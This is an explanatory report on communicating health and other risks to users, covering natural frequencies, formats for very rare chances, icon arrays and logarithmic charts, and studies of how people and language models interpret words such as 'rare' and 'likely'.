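The tempting answer is 99%, but the right one is about 1%. The 99% is the chance of a positive result for someone who has the disease, and the question asks for the chance of the disease for someone with a positive result. These are conditional probabilities, meaning chances within a particular group, and the two groups are very different. Bayes' theorem gives the second as

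(0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0098.

Few people can follow this formula in a chat. Natural frequencies replace it with counts from an imaginary population, here a million people:

| | Has the disease | Healthy | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive test | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| Negative test | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,098 people who test positive, only 99 have the disease, or about 1 in 100. The test is good, but healthy people outnumber sick ones so heavily that even a 1% error rate produces a hundred times as many false alarms as real cases.

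In 1995, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave students problems of this kind, including one about breast cancer screening. The students reasoned correctly in 16% of problems with standard probabilities and 46% of those with natural frequencies. This result did much to establish the idea that frequencies are easier to understand.

However, replacing percentages with frequencies is not enough. "99 in 100 sick people test positive, and 1 in 100 healthy people do" uses only frequencies, but the reader still has to work out how many sick and healthy people there are. In the table, all the counts come from the same million people, so the reader only has to divide 99 by 99 + 9,999. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* reports that in Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's second study, people did no better when percentages described a share of a group than when the same percentages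 described one person's chance. A later reanalysis of their data did find fewer correct answers to problems about individuals, so the wording may matter a little.

Most people still get these problems wrong. In a meta-analysis of twenty years of research, Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs found an average success rate of 24% with natural frequencies and 4% with probabilities. The participants included medical professionals and students as well as lay people.

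Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025) compared natural frequencies with likelihood ratios in *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*. A likelihood ratio is the number by which a test result multiplies the odds of having a disease. In their example, 10 in 1,000 people have a virus, so the odds are 10 to 990, and a positive test multiplies them by 8 to give 80 to 990. The natural-frequency version lists 8 positive results among the 10 infected people and 95 among the 990 uninfected, so 8 of the 103 people who test positive have the virus.

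Each of the 329 medical and psychology students solved the problem in both formats, in random order. With natural frequencies, 36.2% answered correctly, compared with 21.6% with likelihood ratios. The most common mistake with natural frequencies was to answer 8 in 10, which is how often the test detects the virus. The advantage of natural frequencies was clear among the medical students but not statistically significant among the psychology students. It was also larger for people who had met similar problems before, so part of it may come from training.

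The order reversed when the students had to work out what two positive tests in a row would mean: only 10.6% succeeded with likelihood ratios, and 4.9% with natural frequencies. Natural frequencies required them to turn the test's results into rates and apply those to the 8 and the 95, whereas with odds they just multiplied by 8 again. For the rare disease in the earlier example, the likelihood ratio is 99, so one positive test moves the odds from 1:9,999 to 99:9,999. If the two tests' errors are independent, a second positive test moves the odds to 9,801:9,999, raising the chance of having the disease from about 1% to nearly 50%.

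The students also rated the test as more accurate when they saw likelihood ratios, even though the test was the same. They found natural frequencies easier to understand, and for a single test, natural frequencies were in fact easier.

An assistant should do all of this arithmetic for the user. Nearly two-thirds of university students fail even in the better format, so most people asking about a test result probably would too. The assistant should give the answer first and use the counts to explain it: "There's about a 1 in 100 chance that you have it. Out of a million people like you, about 100 have the disease, and 99 of them test positive. But so do about 10,000 healthy people. A second test would give a much clearer answer." The phrase "people like you" matters because the disease is more common among people with symptoms, so their positive results are more likely to be correct. "1 in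 100" is the easiest 1-in-X figure to convert, but the assistant could avoid the format by writing "1%".

### Below 1 in 1,000

None of these results settles how to write the chance of the allergic reaction. The COVID-19 experiments went down to 0.01%, but the smallest risk in the comparison of formats was 0.1%, which is 250 times the chance of the reaction. This is how the two drugs look in four formats:

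| Format | First drug | Second drug | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Percentage | 0.0004% | 0.0025% | Counting the zeros |
| Count out of 100 | 0.0004 in 100 | 0.0025 in 100 | Imagining a fraction of a person |
| Count out of a million | 4 in 1,000,000 | 25 in 1,000,000 | Having a sense of a million |
| 1 in X | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 40,000 | The larger number is the smaller risk |

Percentages work well for common events, but with a figure like 0.0004%, one misplaced zero changes the risk tenfold and overlooking the percent sign changes it a hundredfold. Bonner and colleagues cite some evidence that people find percentages below 1% harder to understand than equivalent frequencies, such as 0.1% compared with 1 in 1,000. They add that the experiments may only have shown that people struggle to move decimal points, since one task was to convert 1 in 1,000 into a percentage. Someone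 who can't do the conversion might still recognise 0.1% as small.

*Verbal Probability Terms for Communicating Clinical Risk (2024)*, a systematic review, recommends counts out of 100 "even for low values", and advises against percentages, counts out of 1,000 and the 1-in-X format. This makes sense for a risk of 2 or 3 in 100, but for the allergic reaction it would mean telling the user that 0.0004 people in every 100 will have one, which loses the only advantage of a count, that it refers to whole people. The reviewers mainly studied words for probability, and the least likely term they recommend stands for a 10% chance, so they may not have had such rare events in mind. They also use "natural frequency" loosely, for any count out of 100, so readers could mistake evidence that natural frequencies help people interpret test results for evidence about how to present a single chance.

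A count out of a million gives both drugs' risks in whole people, which makes them easy to compare. But it needs a large total, and Bonner and colleagues report that people understand and remember small totals such as 100 better than large ones such as 10,000. In one small experiment behind this advice, people's main trouble was forgetting the total. Someone who remembers only the "4" from "4 in a million" no longer knows that the risk is tiny. Many adults also have a poor sense of where a million belongs, as the number-line experiments showed.

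The 1-in-X format is compact, and many leaflets and news reports use it. Its tendency to make chances seem larger may also weaken as the chances get smaller. In the COVID-19 experiments, the gap between formats seemed to narrow at 0.1%, but the researchers described this only as a possible trend. If the trend continues below 0.1%, the format would do the least harm for the rarest events, where people use it most often.

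The 1-in-X format may partly explain why the participants would pay the same premium whether a chemical accident had a 1 in 100,000 or a 1 in 10 million chance. They saw the risks in that format, where only the total changes, so they could have missed the difference if people neglect totals. The risks would have looked far less alike as counts of 100 and 1 out of 10 million. But each participant saw only one risk, so "100 in 10 million" might have meant no more to them than "1 in 100,000". An experiment that gave the same tiny risks in several formats could separate these explanations.

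Adding a time period can also change how people perceive a chance. In one experiment, people felt less threatened by a 1-in-X chance, and less inclined to act on it, when they also read that it meant one case every 3,500 years. A shorter interval had no effect. Ancker and colleagues consider a single finding of this kind insufficient evidence, and describing a chance this way has the same weakness as the term "100-year flood".

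When a drug has both common and rare side effects, the advice to keep totals small also conflicts with the advice to keep them the same. Suppose 10 in 100 people get a headache and 4 in a million have the allergic reaction. A reader who looks mainly at the 10 and the 4 might think headaches are two or three times as common, when they are 25,000 times as common. Using a million for both gives 100,000 and 4, which shows the gap but makes the headache risk harder to picture. An assistant could list common effects out of 100 and rare ones out of a million, and say that everything in the second list is far less likely than anything in the first.

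Until someone tests these formats at one in a million, a count out of a power of ten seems the best default for very small chances. The assistant should choose a total large enough to give whole numbers for all the risks the user needs to compare, and write it as a word, such as "million", so the user doesn't have to count zeros. For chances of 1% or more, a percentage or a count out of 100 will do. Bonner and colleagues found no advantage in giving a percentage and a frequency together, so the assistant needs a second format only to match a figure the user has already seen.

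To compare the two drugs, the assistant might write: "The '1 in 250,000' in your leaflet means about 4 in every million people who take this drug have a severe reaction. For the other drug, it's about 25 in every million. If a million people took each drug, about 21 more would have a severe reaction on the other one."

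## Do pictures help people see a tiny proportion or a huge range?

A reader who is told "4 in a million" has to imagine the other 999,996 people. A picture can show everyone, at least when the total is small enough to draw. Medical leaflets and websites often use an icon array, a grid in which each symbol stands for one person and the coloured symbols are the people affected. For a 3% chance, the grid might have ten rows of ten figures, with three figures coloured. The reader can count the three and also see at a glance that they are a small part of the whole.

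### What a grid changes

Ancker and colleagues compared icon arrays with plain numbers and graded the evidence as they did for number formats. The table gives their results for how large a chance seems and how much it worries people.

| What the reader sees | How large the chance seems | Worry | Grade for size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A grid of everyone, instead of a percentage or count | Smaller | Unclear | Strong |
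| Only the affected people, instead of a count | Larger | No change | Strong |
| A count such as 3 in 100, with a grid of everyone added | No change | No change | Strong |
| A 1-in-X figure, with a grid of everyone added | Possibly smaller | Not tested | Moderate |

The first "strong" rating looks too high. In five findings, a grid made the chance seem smaller than a number did, but nearly as many showed no difference, and under the reviewers' own rules such mixed evidence is moderate.

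An assistant that shows a picture will nearly always give the number too, so the third row is the most relevant. Adding a grid to "3 in 100" probably won't change how worried the user is, but it may help them understand the count. *Beyond Fracture Probability* (2026), an article on explaining the risk of broken bones, reports that adding icon arrays to numbers substantially improves comprehension, even among people with very low numeracy.

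The last row of the table suggests that when a user asks about a leaflet that says "1 in 12", a grid with one coloured figure and eleven white ones may offset some of the exaggeration that the 1-in-X format causes. But two of the three findings showed this effect only under certain conditions, and rewriting the chance as about 8 in 100 is simpler.

Numerator-only graphics show only the affected people. Okan, Stone and colleagues (2020) found in *Probability Size Matters* that these graphics distort small chances most. In their first experiment, 1,810 American adults saw a graphic about a made-up infectious disease, with black circles for the people who would catch it. Some saw only those circles, while others saw all 1,000 people at risk, and the graphic's title stated the total in both cases. After the graphic disappeared, participants chose one of five ranges for the number of cases to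 expect in a city of 100,000. When the disease affected 1 person in 1,000, 64% of those who had seen all 1,000 people chose the right range, compared with 30% of those who had seen a single circle.

At 10% and 20%, the people who saw only the affected circles did better. Okan and colleagues think the answer options caused this, because the correct range was also the highest one, so people who overestimated the risk still chose it. Their second experiment asked for numbers instead of ranges. In that experiment, people who saw only the affected circles understood the absolute risks less well, and this effect did not clearly depend on how large the risk was.

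These pictures also made people more supportive of precautions, such as recommending a vaccine, though in the first experiment only for risks of 0.1% and 1%. That effect might be useful in a health campaign, but an assistant trying to help the user judge the risk accurately should either draw the whole population or leave the picture out.

### Icon arrays or bar charts

A bar chart can also show part of a whole, if its axis runs to 100%. Kandel, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Graphical Perception of Icon Arrays versus Bar Charts for Value Comparisons*, compared bar charts with icon arrays in two online experiments. In the first, people saw two values between 0 and 100 for two seconds, as either bars or grids of 100 figures, and estimated the difference. When the difference was below 20 or above 80, they were off by an average of 2.4 points with grids and 3.6 with bars. For differences in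 between, the errors were closer, at 5.5 points with grids and 6.0 with bars. Grids probably helped most at the ends of the range because fewer symbols are easier to count at a glance.

Estimates were more accurate when the charts also highlighted the difference in yellow. If 3 in 100 people get a side effect on one drug and 5 in 100 get it on another, an assistant could therefore draw two grids side by side and give the two extra people their own colour.

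The second experiment asked people to choose between two cancer drugs after seeing each drug's survival figures for three seconds. In some pairs, one drug's figures were shown with bars and the other's with a grid. When the drugs were equally effective, people who scored well on a test of numeracy and graph reading picked the drug shown with bars 55% of the time. This bias is small, but an assistant can easily avoid it by using the same kind of chart for every option.

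### Grids that move

A chat program can also show pictures that move or respond to clicks. These could in theory help convey rare events, since people respond differently to chances they have experienced than to chances they have read about. For example, a grid that hides its symbols until the user clicks on them gives the user a little experience of how rarely the bad outcome occurs.

*Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability* (Ancker, Benda and Zikmund-Fisher, 2024) found that only 24 of 181 studies of health graphics used any animation or interaction. Designers mainly used these features to simulate experience, show that chance is random, direct attention to one item at a time, or make people think harder about the number. None of these approaches has consistently done better than a still picture. Some animations beat numbers alone, but any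 picture might have done that.

*Animated Graphics for Comparing Two Risks* (Zikmund-Fisher, Witteman and colleagues, 2012) reports one of the largest trials, in which 4,198 adults imagined having thyroid cancer and chose between two equally effective treatments. Both caused fatigue in 11% of patients, but one caused mouth and throat problems in 16% and the other in 14%, so the second was the better choice. Each participant saw the side effects in one of ten designs. Two were still grids, with the coloured squares either grouped or scattered. In the other eight, the squares appeared one by one, shuffled around, settled into a group, or did some combination of these.

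No animation did significantly better than the still grid with grouped squares. Among the more numerate participants, 85% chose the better treatment with that grid, but only 68% did so when they had to press a button to shuffle scattered squares. Less numerate participants chose correctly about three-quarters of the time with every design. People also gave the shuffling grids low ratings. The only animation that did well on every measure added grouped squares one at a time.

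Simulated experience would be even harder to use for the allergic reaction. At 1 in 250,000, a user who clicked on one person every second would need nearly three days, on average, to find one reaction. Speeding up the clicks would take away the experience the animation was meant to give.

### A million people on a screen

Icon arrays usually have 100 or 1,000 symbols. A grid showing 4 people in a million, with each symbol ten pixels wide and ten high, would need 100 million pixels, about 48 times as many as a full-HD monitor has. At one pixel per person, the grid would fit in a square of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, but the four coloured pixels would look like dust on the screen. An assistant that draws only the four red figures has made a numerator-only graphic, which leaves out the rest of the million, and the chance it shows is far smaller than any that Okan and colleagues tested.

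One alternative is to spread the people over many pages. Weinstein, Sandman and Hallman tried a display for very small chances in *Testing a Visual Display to Explain Small Probabilities* (1994). Ancker and colleagues describe an experiment by Weinstein's group that used sheets with very large numbers of typed dots. Participants perceived the probability no differently with the dots than with a plain frequency. The dots might still convey how large the total is, which a measure of perceived probability would not pick up. If a page holds 10,000 dots, the allergic reaction is one coloured dot in 25 pages, and an assistant can say that without drawing anything.

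A magnified view shows the full picture in one panel and enlarges the differences in a second panel beside it. *Risk communication formats for low probability events* (Dolan and Iadarola, 2008) used this format for two imaginary cancer screening programmes that cut the number of cancers from 53 in 1,000 people to 38 or 29. The researchers asked 29 volunteers which of six displays they preferred. The volunteers' favourite combined a magnified bar chart with a flow diagram, and the magnified icon array by itself came last. The study did not test whether anyone understood the risks better, and its smallest risk was 2.9%, more than 7,000 times the chance of the allergic reaction.

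Smaller chances also need more magnification. A chance of 4 in a million must be magnified 25,000 times to fill a tenth of the enlarged panel, and a reader who looks only at that panel will see what looks like a 10% risk. Dolan and Iadarola's left-hand panel helps prevent this mistake by showing the whole, but at 4 in a million it would look empty.

A nested zoom divides the enlargement into steps. Suppose the first grid has 100 squares, each standing for 10,000 people, so that it covers a million. If the four reactions occur in different squares, four squares contain one each. The reader opens one of them and finds 100 smaller squares of 100 people, only one of which contains the reaction. Opening that one reveals 100 people, one of them coloured. The chance is the product of the three steps:

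4/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 4/1,000,000.

This resembles the hierarchical alignment lessons that helped students with geological time, but they don't show whether zooming would help with probabilities. Zooming could easily mislead, because if the first grid colours four whole squares, it looks exactly like an icon array for a 4% chance, and the last grid looks like one for 1%. The first grid should instead have a tiny dot in each of the four squares, and every grid should have a label showing how many people one square represents.

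### Equal steps for every factor of ten

A logarithmic scale, with the same length for every tenfold increase, can show common and rare events together. Take a vertical ladder 12 centimetres tall, with 1 in 10 million at the bottom and 1 in 10 at the top. The range covers six factors of ten, so each gets 2 centimetres, and the height of a chance *p* in centimetres is

2 × (7 + log₁₀ *p*).

The table compares this ladder with an ordinary, evenly spaced one of the same height that runs from zero to 1 in 10.

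| Chance | Height on the logarithmic ladder | Height on the ordinary ladder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 12 cm | 12 cm |
| 1 in 100 | 10 cm | 1.2 cm |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 cm | 1.2 mm |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6 cm | 0.12 mm |
| 1 in 40,000 (the second drug) | 4.8 cm | 0.03 mm |
| 1 in 250,000 (the first drug) | 3.2 cm | 0.005 mm |
| 1 in a million | 2 cm | 0.001 mm |
| 1 in 10 million | 0 cm | 0.0001 mm |

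On the ordinary ladder, both drugs' reactions are less than a hair's width above zero, so the reader can see that they are tiny but cannot tell them apart. The logarithmic ladder separates them by 1.6 centimetres, but it puts the first drug's reaction about a quarter of the way up. A reader who assumes the ladder is evenly spaced from zero would conclude that the chance is about a quarter of 1 in 10, or 2.7%, which is nearly 7,000 times too high. A logarithmic scale has no zero, because each step down divides the chance by ten.

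These ladders seem to make risks look larger. In all five findings that Ancker and colleagues reviewed, people thought a chance was higher, or worried about it more, when they saw it on a logarithmic line marked with other risks than when they read it as 1 in X. The reviewers graded this evidence as strong. The effect is striking because the 1-in-X format already makes chances seem higher than they are.

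Misreading the scale could explain this, but so could the other risks on the line, which appeared only in the picture. A chance can seem substantial when compared with something rarer. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to give some people the same comparison risks as a written list and others the ladder without them.

An evenly spaced ladder can have the opposite effect. In the nuclear-waste experiment described earlier, homeowners who saw their radiation level marked almost at the bottom of an evenly spaced chart felt less threatened than those who got only the figures. That chart also included comparisons and a level at which to act, so the spacing may not have been the reason. But if position matters, whoever chooses the scale can make the same risk look alarming or negligible.

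### Reading a logarithmic chart

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, newspapers often plotted deaths on a logarithmic scale, which turns steady exponential growth into a straight line. In *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed about 2,000 US residents the country's death toll on either a logarithmic or an ordinary chart. They then asked which of two six-day periods had the larger increase in deaths. About 84% of those who saw the ordinary chart answered correctly, compared with about 41% of those who saw the logarithmic one.

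The gap was even wider, about 92% against 10% for the logarithmic chart, when the disease was imaginary and people could not rely on what they knew from the news. A score of 10% is much worse than guessing, so the logarithmic chart led people to the wrong answer, presumably because a flattening curve seems to rise by less even when each step covers more deaths than the last.

Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020) surveyed 2,500 Canadians that April for *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support*. Whether a chart used a logarithmic or a linear scale made no difference to people's support for staying at home, or to when they expected to return to work. But people who saw no chart gave much the same answers, and over half of all respondents already fully supported the confinement measures. The survey did not test whether people could read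 the charts, so it does not contradict the finding that people misread them.

Other experiments found a real advantage for logarithmic charts in predicting growth. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021) reports that people anticipated an epidemic's growth more intuitively on a logarithmic scale, perhaps because they only had to extend a straight line. Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023), in *Is my visualization better than yours?*, suspected that earlier results conflicted because the tasks differed. They gave 95 students in Lithuania both kinds of task, using invented case counts for three countries:

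| Task | Correct with ordinary chart | Correct with logarithmic chart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read a value halfway between the 100 and 1,000 marks on the logarithmic chart | 86% | 42% |
| Say when cases rose more | 95% | 42% |
| Predict which of two countries a third would follow | 60% | 96% |

The value halfway between 100 and 1,000 on a logarithmic scale is about 300, because 300 is roughly three times 100 and 1,000 is roughly three times 300, but many students answered 500. Computer science students did no better than language students at first. A short lesson reduced mistakes with both kinds of chart, and the computer science students gained more from it.

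The different tasks do not explain everything, because Romano and colleagues also asked for predictions, and people made better ones with the ordinary chart. The reason may be that growth had become slower and less steady, since a logarithmic chart makes prediction easier when a quantity keeps multiplying at the same rate. Cases had been doubling about every three days early in the pandemic, whereas the US death toll grew by 39% in the week people were predicting.

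Logarithmic charts create the same difficulty with money. On an axis from $1 billion to $10 trillion, the $50 billion saving would reach 42% of the way up and the $2 trillion deficit 83%, so the saving would look about half as large as the deficit. Two bars on an ordinary scale are much clearer here. If the deficit's bar is 20 centimetres long, the saving's is half a centimetre, and both fit on a laptop screen.

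### When an assistant should draw

An assistant should consider an icon array for chances of at least 1%, or as low as about 1 in 1,000 if the screen has room for a thousand symbols. The array is most useful when the user is comparing two options or has trouble with the count. A user who only wants to know whether 3 in 100 is common may not need one.

For the allergic reaction, a sentence will usually work better than a picture. If the user wants to compare several rare and common risks, a logarithmic ladder can show them all, but the assistant should explain the spacing beside it: "Each mark stands for a chance ten times as high as the mark below. This ladder has no zero, so a risk a quarter of the way up can still be extremely rare." Some users will still misread the ladder, because this caption is shorter than the lesson in Melnik-Leroy and colleagues' experiment, so the assistant should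 give the written count first.

Every picture should show the total, what one symbol represents, and the period it covers. A magnified panel should also show its magnification, preferably in words such as "this strip shows 40 of the million people". For a grid, the assistant should write code to place the symbols, or at least count them, because a generated illustration with five coloured figures instead of three shows the wrong risk.

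Many users will never see the picture, because they have a slow connection, a text-only chat or a screen reader (software that reads the screen aloud). Emoji grids are especially unhelpful to screen reader users, because the software may read out "white circle" 97 times. The assistant should supply a real image with a short description, such as "Grid of 100 people, 3 coloured: 3 in 100 people get this side effect", and repeat the count in the main text. Adding a grid to a count seems to change neither perceived probability nor worry, so users who get only the count should form much the same impression of the risk, though those with low numeracy may understand it less well without the grid. A chart of deficits also needs a small table of the figures, because a description such as "a steeply rising line" doesn't give the amounts.

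## Do words such as "rare" mean the same to models, doctors and patients?

An assistant could simply say that the allergic reaction is "very rare", without giving a number. Doctors often talk this way. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey in which only about 35% of obstetricians and gynaecologists said they routinely used numbers to discuss screening tests. In another, family doctors described heart disease risk with numbers or charts in 27% of visits.

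Researchers call words such as "rare" and "likely" verbal probability terms when they replace a number. All 198 patient decision aids examined in *How Inclusive Are Patient Decision Aids for People with Limited Health Literacy?* used them, and 49 had at least one section with no numbers. The terms work only if the writer and the reader have roughly the same chance in mind.

### Official definitions

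In 1998 the European Commission defined five of these terms for describing side effects in medicine leaflets. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) lists the frequency range for each term, which the table restates as counts per million.

| Term | Chance | People affected per million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very common | 1 in 10 or more | 100,000 or more |
| Common | 1 in 100 up to 1 in 10 | 10,000 to 100,000 |
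| Uncommon | 1 in 1,000 up to 1 in 100 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| Rare | 1 in 10,000 up to 1 in 1,000 | 100 to 1,000 |
| Very rare | Less than 1 in 10,000 | Fewer than 100 |

A sixth label, "not known", covers side effects whose frequency nobody can estimate from the available data.

The three middle bands each cover a factor of ten, and "very rare" has no lower limit. The two drugs compared earlier have 4 and 25 reactions per million. Both rates count as "very rare", so a patient choosing between the drugs by these words would see no difference.

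Some leaflets print a figure next to the word. *Insufficient correctness of package inserts for psychotropic drugs in Germany* quotes the wording "rare: may affect up to 1 in 1000 people treated", which gives only the top of the frequency band. If a leaflet lists the allergic reaction as "very rare: may affect up to 1 in 10,000 people", a reader who takes that as the actual figure will overestimate the chance by a factor of 25.

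"Rare" also has a different official meaning for diseases. In the United States, a disease is rare if fewer than 200,000 Americans have it at any one time, which Vanderbilt Health calculates as fewer than 1 person in 1,650. This definition is based on how many people have a disease, not on the chance of getting it from a treatment, so an assistant shouldn't use one definition to explain the other.

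### What readers take the words to mean

Andreadis and colleagues reviewed 33 studies of lay people, most of which asked what percentage a word suggested. The average answer for "rare" ranged from 7% to 21% across samples, and the pooled average was 10%, at least a hundred times what the word means on a European label. "Common" averaged 59%, although on the label it means at most 10%. Individual answers ranged from 0 to 80% for "rare" and from 10% to 100% for "common", so one patient can take "rare" to mean a higher probability than another takes "common" to mean.

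Büchter and colleagues combined ten randomised trials in which people read a leaflet with either words or numbers and then estimated the chance of a side effect. Compared with numbers, words raised the estimates by about 35 percentage points for "common" side effects and 10 points for "rare" ones. The people who got numbers also overestimated. In the trials that reported it, only 9% to 50% of them gave the probability stated in the leaflet.

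*Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 120 patients taking statins. Patients who were told a side effect was "rare" estimated its likelihood at 18.0% on average, while those who saw the equivalent number estimated it at 2.1%. The number removed most of the error, but 2.1% is still more than 20 times the upper limit of the "rare" band.

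Doctors don't reliably use the official meanings either. In a German survey, only 3.5% of doctors gave the intended value for a "common" side effect and 0.9% for a "rare" one. Pharmacists did slightly better, at 5.8% and 1.9%. So a patient who hears "rare" from a doctor can't assume the doctor means fewer than 1 in 1,000.

The gap between lay readings and the label may be smaller than these averages suggest, because the answers depend on how researchers ask. Few people would think to write "0.05%" in a box that asks for a percentage, and a handful of answers like 50% pull an average up. One study in the review by Andreadis and colleagues gave 262 women who had been treated for breast cancer a choice of chances from 1 in 100 down to 1 in 10,000. For "rare", 58% of them chose 1 in 10,000, the bottom of the label's band. The highest option was 1 in 100, so the study can't show how many would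 have said 10%, but anyone who thought so could have picked 1 in 100. This problem matters less for the trials that compared words with numbers, because both groups answered in the same format.

People may also understand that a "rare" side effect is unlikely without giving a sensible percentage. In a survey of 1,003 English adults that Yang and colleagues describe, 45.0% considered "common" side effects likely or very likely, compared with 5.8% for "rare" ones and 4.1% for "very rare" ones. But respondents hardly distinguished "rare" from "very rare", even though the second can be a thousand times less likely.

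### Four chatbots and ten words

In *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025) simulated patients asking chatbots what terms such as "rare" mean. In March 2025, they sent 800 questions to each of four models. The questions covered ten terms and varied in how serious the condition was and how anxious the patient sounded.

In the first experiment, which didn't restrict the form of the answers, the models often gave no number. ChatGPT-4o gave none in 93.5% of its answers, Gemini 2.0 in 93.0%, Grok 2.0 in 76.1% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 30.9%. Answers without a number were more frequent when the condition was severe (an odds ratio of 3.25) and when the wording was anxious (4.63). An odds ratio multiplies the odds of such an answer, not the number of them, so a model that gave no number for half of the calm questions would give none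 for about 82% of the anxious ones. Anxious wording also made the answers 69% longer, so the most worried patients got more text and were less likely to find a number in it.

In the second experiment, the models were instructed to give a single probability. For calm questions about mild conditions, the table compares their answers with the label bands and the lay averages from the 2021 review. All figures are percentages.

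| Term | Label band | Lay readers | Average of four models | Lowest and highest model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rare | 0.01–0.1 | 10.0 | 4.2 | 1.6–6.0 |
| Uncommon | 0.1–1 | 17.6 | 11.8 | 9.5–15.0 |
| Unlikely | None | 17.7 | 19.2 | 18.0–20.5 |
| Possible | None | 43.3 | 30.0 | 13.8–55.5 |
| Common | 1–10 | 58.7 | 36.2 | 16.5–65.5 |
| Very common | 10 or more | 60.1 | 64.8 | 41.8–80.0 |
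| Probable | None | 69.9 | 69.5 | 63.0–75.0 |
| Likely | None | 71.9 | 69.1 | 66.8–74.2 |
| Usual | None | 75.4 | 42.0 | 15.1–52.5 |
| Very likely | None | 84.3 | 82.2 | 77.0–90.0 |

The four models' average estimate for "rare" was 4.2%. On a label, "rare" means 0.01% to 0.1%, so the average is 42 to 420 times too high by that standard. Out of a million patients, the label's range is 100 to 1,000 people, while 4.2% is 42,000. Even the lowest of the four estimates was at least 16 times too high.

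Jackson and colleagues conclude that the models were closer to lay readers than to the official guidance and could amplify patients' misunderstandings. The results for "rare" and "uncommon" fit that conclusion, but the models put "usual" far below the lay average, and their figures for "common" differed by a factor of four. Claude 3.5 Sonnet put "common" at 16.5%, below its 20.5% for "unlikely". Perhaps its figure for "common" partly reflects how drug labels use the word, while its figure for "unlikely" reflects everyday usage.

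A good reply to "what does rare mean?" also depends on where the user met the word, which neither a bare 4.2% nor a refusal takes into account. If the word comes from a European leaflet, the European bands apply and 4.2% is plainly wrong. If it comes from a conversation with a doctor, no official definition applies, and the German survey suggests that the doctor probably had some other figure in mind.

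All four models are now out of date. Newer models may well reproduce the label bands more accurately, but later studies have mostly tested other words.

### Newer models and everyday words

In a study in *npj Complexity*, Mayank Kejriwal and colleagues at the University of Southern California compared how models and people interpret 17 phrases, such as "probable" and "little chance". The models differed significantly from people on 13 of them, as Ballon reports in *When "Probably" Isn't Enough* (2026). People took "likely" to mean a probability of about two-thirds, while GPT-4 often put it nearer four-fifths. The gap was smaller for extreme phrases such as "almost no chance". The study used old models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and GPT-4 was sometimes further from people than GPT-3.5 was.

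Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, tested 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They gave each model eleven terms without context and asked for a whole number from 0 to 100 for each term. On average, the models ranked the terms in the same order as people did, and their figures were close to people's for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". Most of their other figures were somewhat higher. The largest difference was for "possible", at about 51 for models and 37 for people.

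These results don't establish that models always read words as stronger than people do. In Jackson and colleagues' medical questions, the models placed "possible" well below the lay average and "likely" slightly below it. The studies used different models, questions and human averages, any of which could explain the difference in results.

Petridis and colleagues looked closely at negative terms and found that the models assigned higher probabilities to "unlikely" and "improbable" than people did. If a model uses "unlikely" for a higher probability than its reader assumes, "side effects are unlikely" will reassure the reader too much, and "recovery is unlikely" will sound too bleak. The models seemed to shift negative terms more than positive ones, but the extra shift averaged only 2.1 percentage points (*p* = 0.05) and was not significant when the models also had to explain their answers.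 The researchers call this result suggestive. There is firmer evidence that models treat opposites more symmetrically than people do. People's figures for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, while the models' add up to about 96, close to the 100 that exact opposites would give.

The same researchers asked each model to turn a number into a word and then, in a separate query, to turn the word back into a number. GPT-5.5 missed the original number by an average of 4.5 points. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, missed by 27.7, which is worse than answering "50" every time (an average error of about 25). Because the same model did both conversions, the test measures self-consistency, not whether a person would recover the number. An error of 4.5 points is harmless at 60%, but for the allergic reaction it would be about four orders of magnitude. On a scale of whole numbers from 0 to 100, such a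 small chance can only be given as zero.

A model's assessment of a claim can affect how it interprets a probability word in that claim. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belém, Kelly and colleagues asked models how sure another person was of a statement. According to Petridis and colleagues' summary, models gave the same phrase a higher probability when they treated the statement as true, and this bias was much larger than in people. If a user writes, "My doctor says it's likely that the tablets caused my rash", an assistant might misjudge how sure the doctor was because of its own assessment of the tablets.

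An assistant also uses these words about its own answers, as in "this is probably the right dose". Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *“very likely” Means “uncertain”?*, collected typical human readings of 115 such phrases and found that models use them for noticeably different levels of confidence than people do. For example, models often use "possible" when their confidence is higher than a person's would be.

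### From a number to a word

An assistant that already has a figure faces the opposite task of choosing a word for it. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested nine models on this. Each model saw 100 simulated estimates of an event's probability, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12, and picked one of seven terms for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". It also picked one of seven terms for how certain the estimates were. The scenarios included floods, gambling and a severe allergic reaction to a painkiller.

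The score starts by comparing cases that received different words. If a model calls one case "likely" and another "unlikely", the first should have the higher chance. The researchers counted the share of such pairs in the right order, with ties worth half, and then reduced it for models that left some words unused:

score = share of pairs in the right order × log(words used) / log(words available).

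A model that ordered everything perfectly but used only three of the seven words would score log 3 / log 7, or about 0.56.

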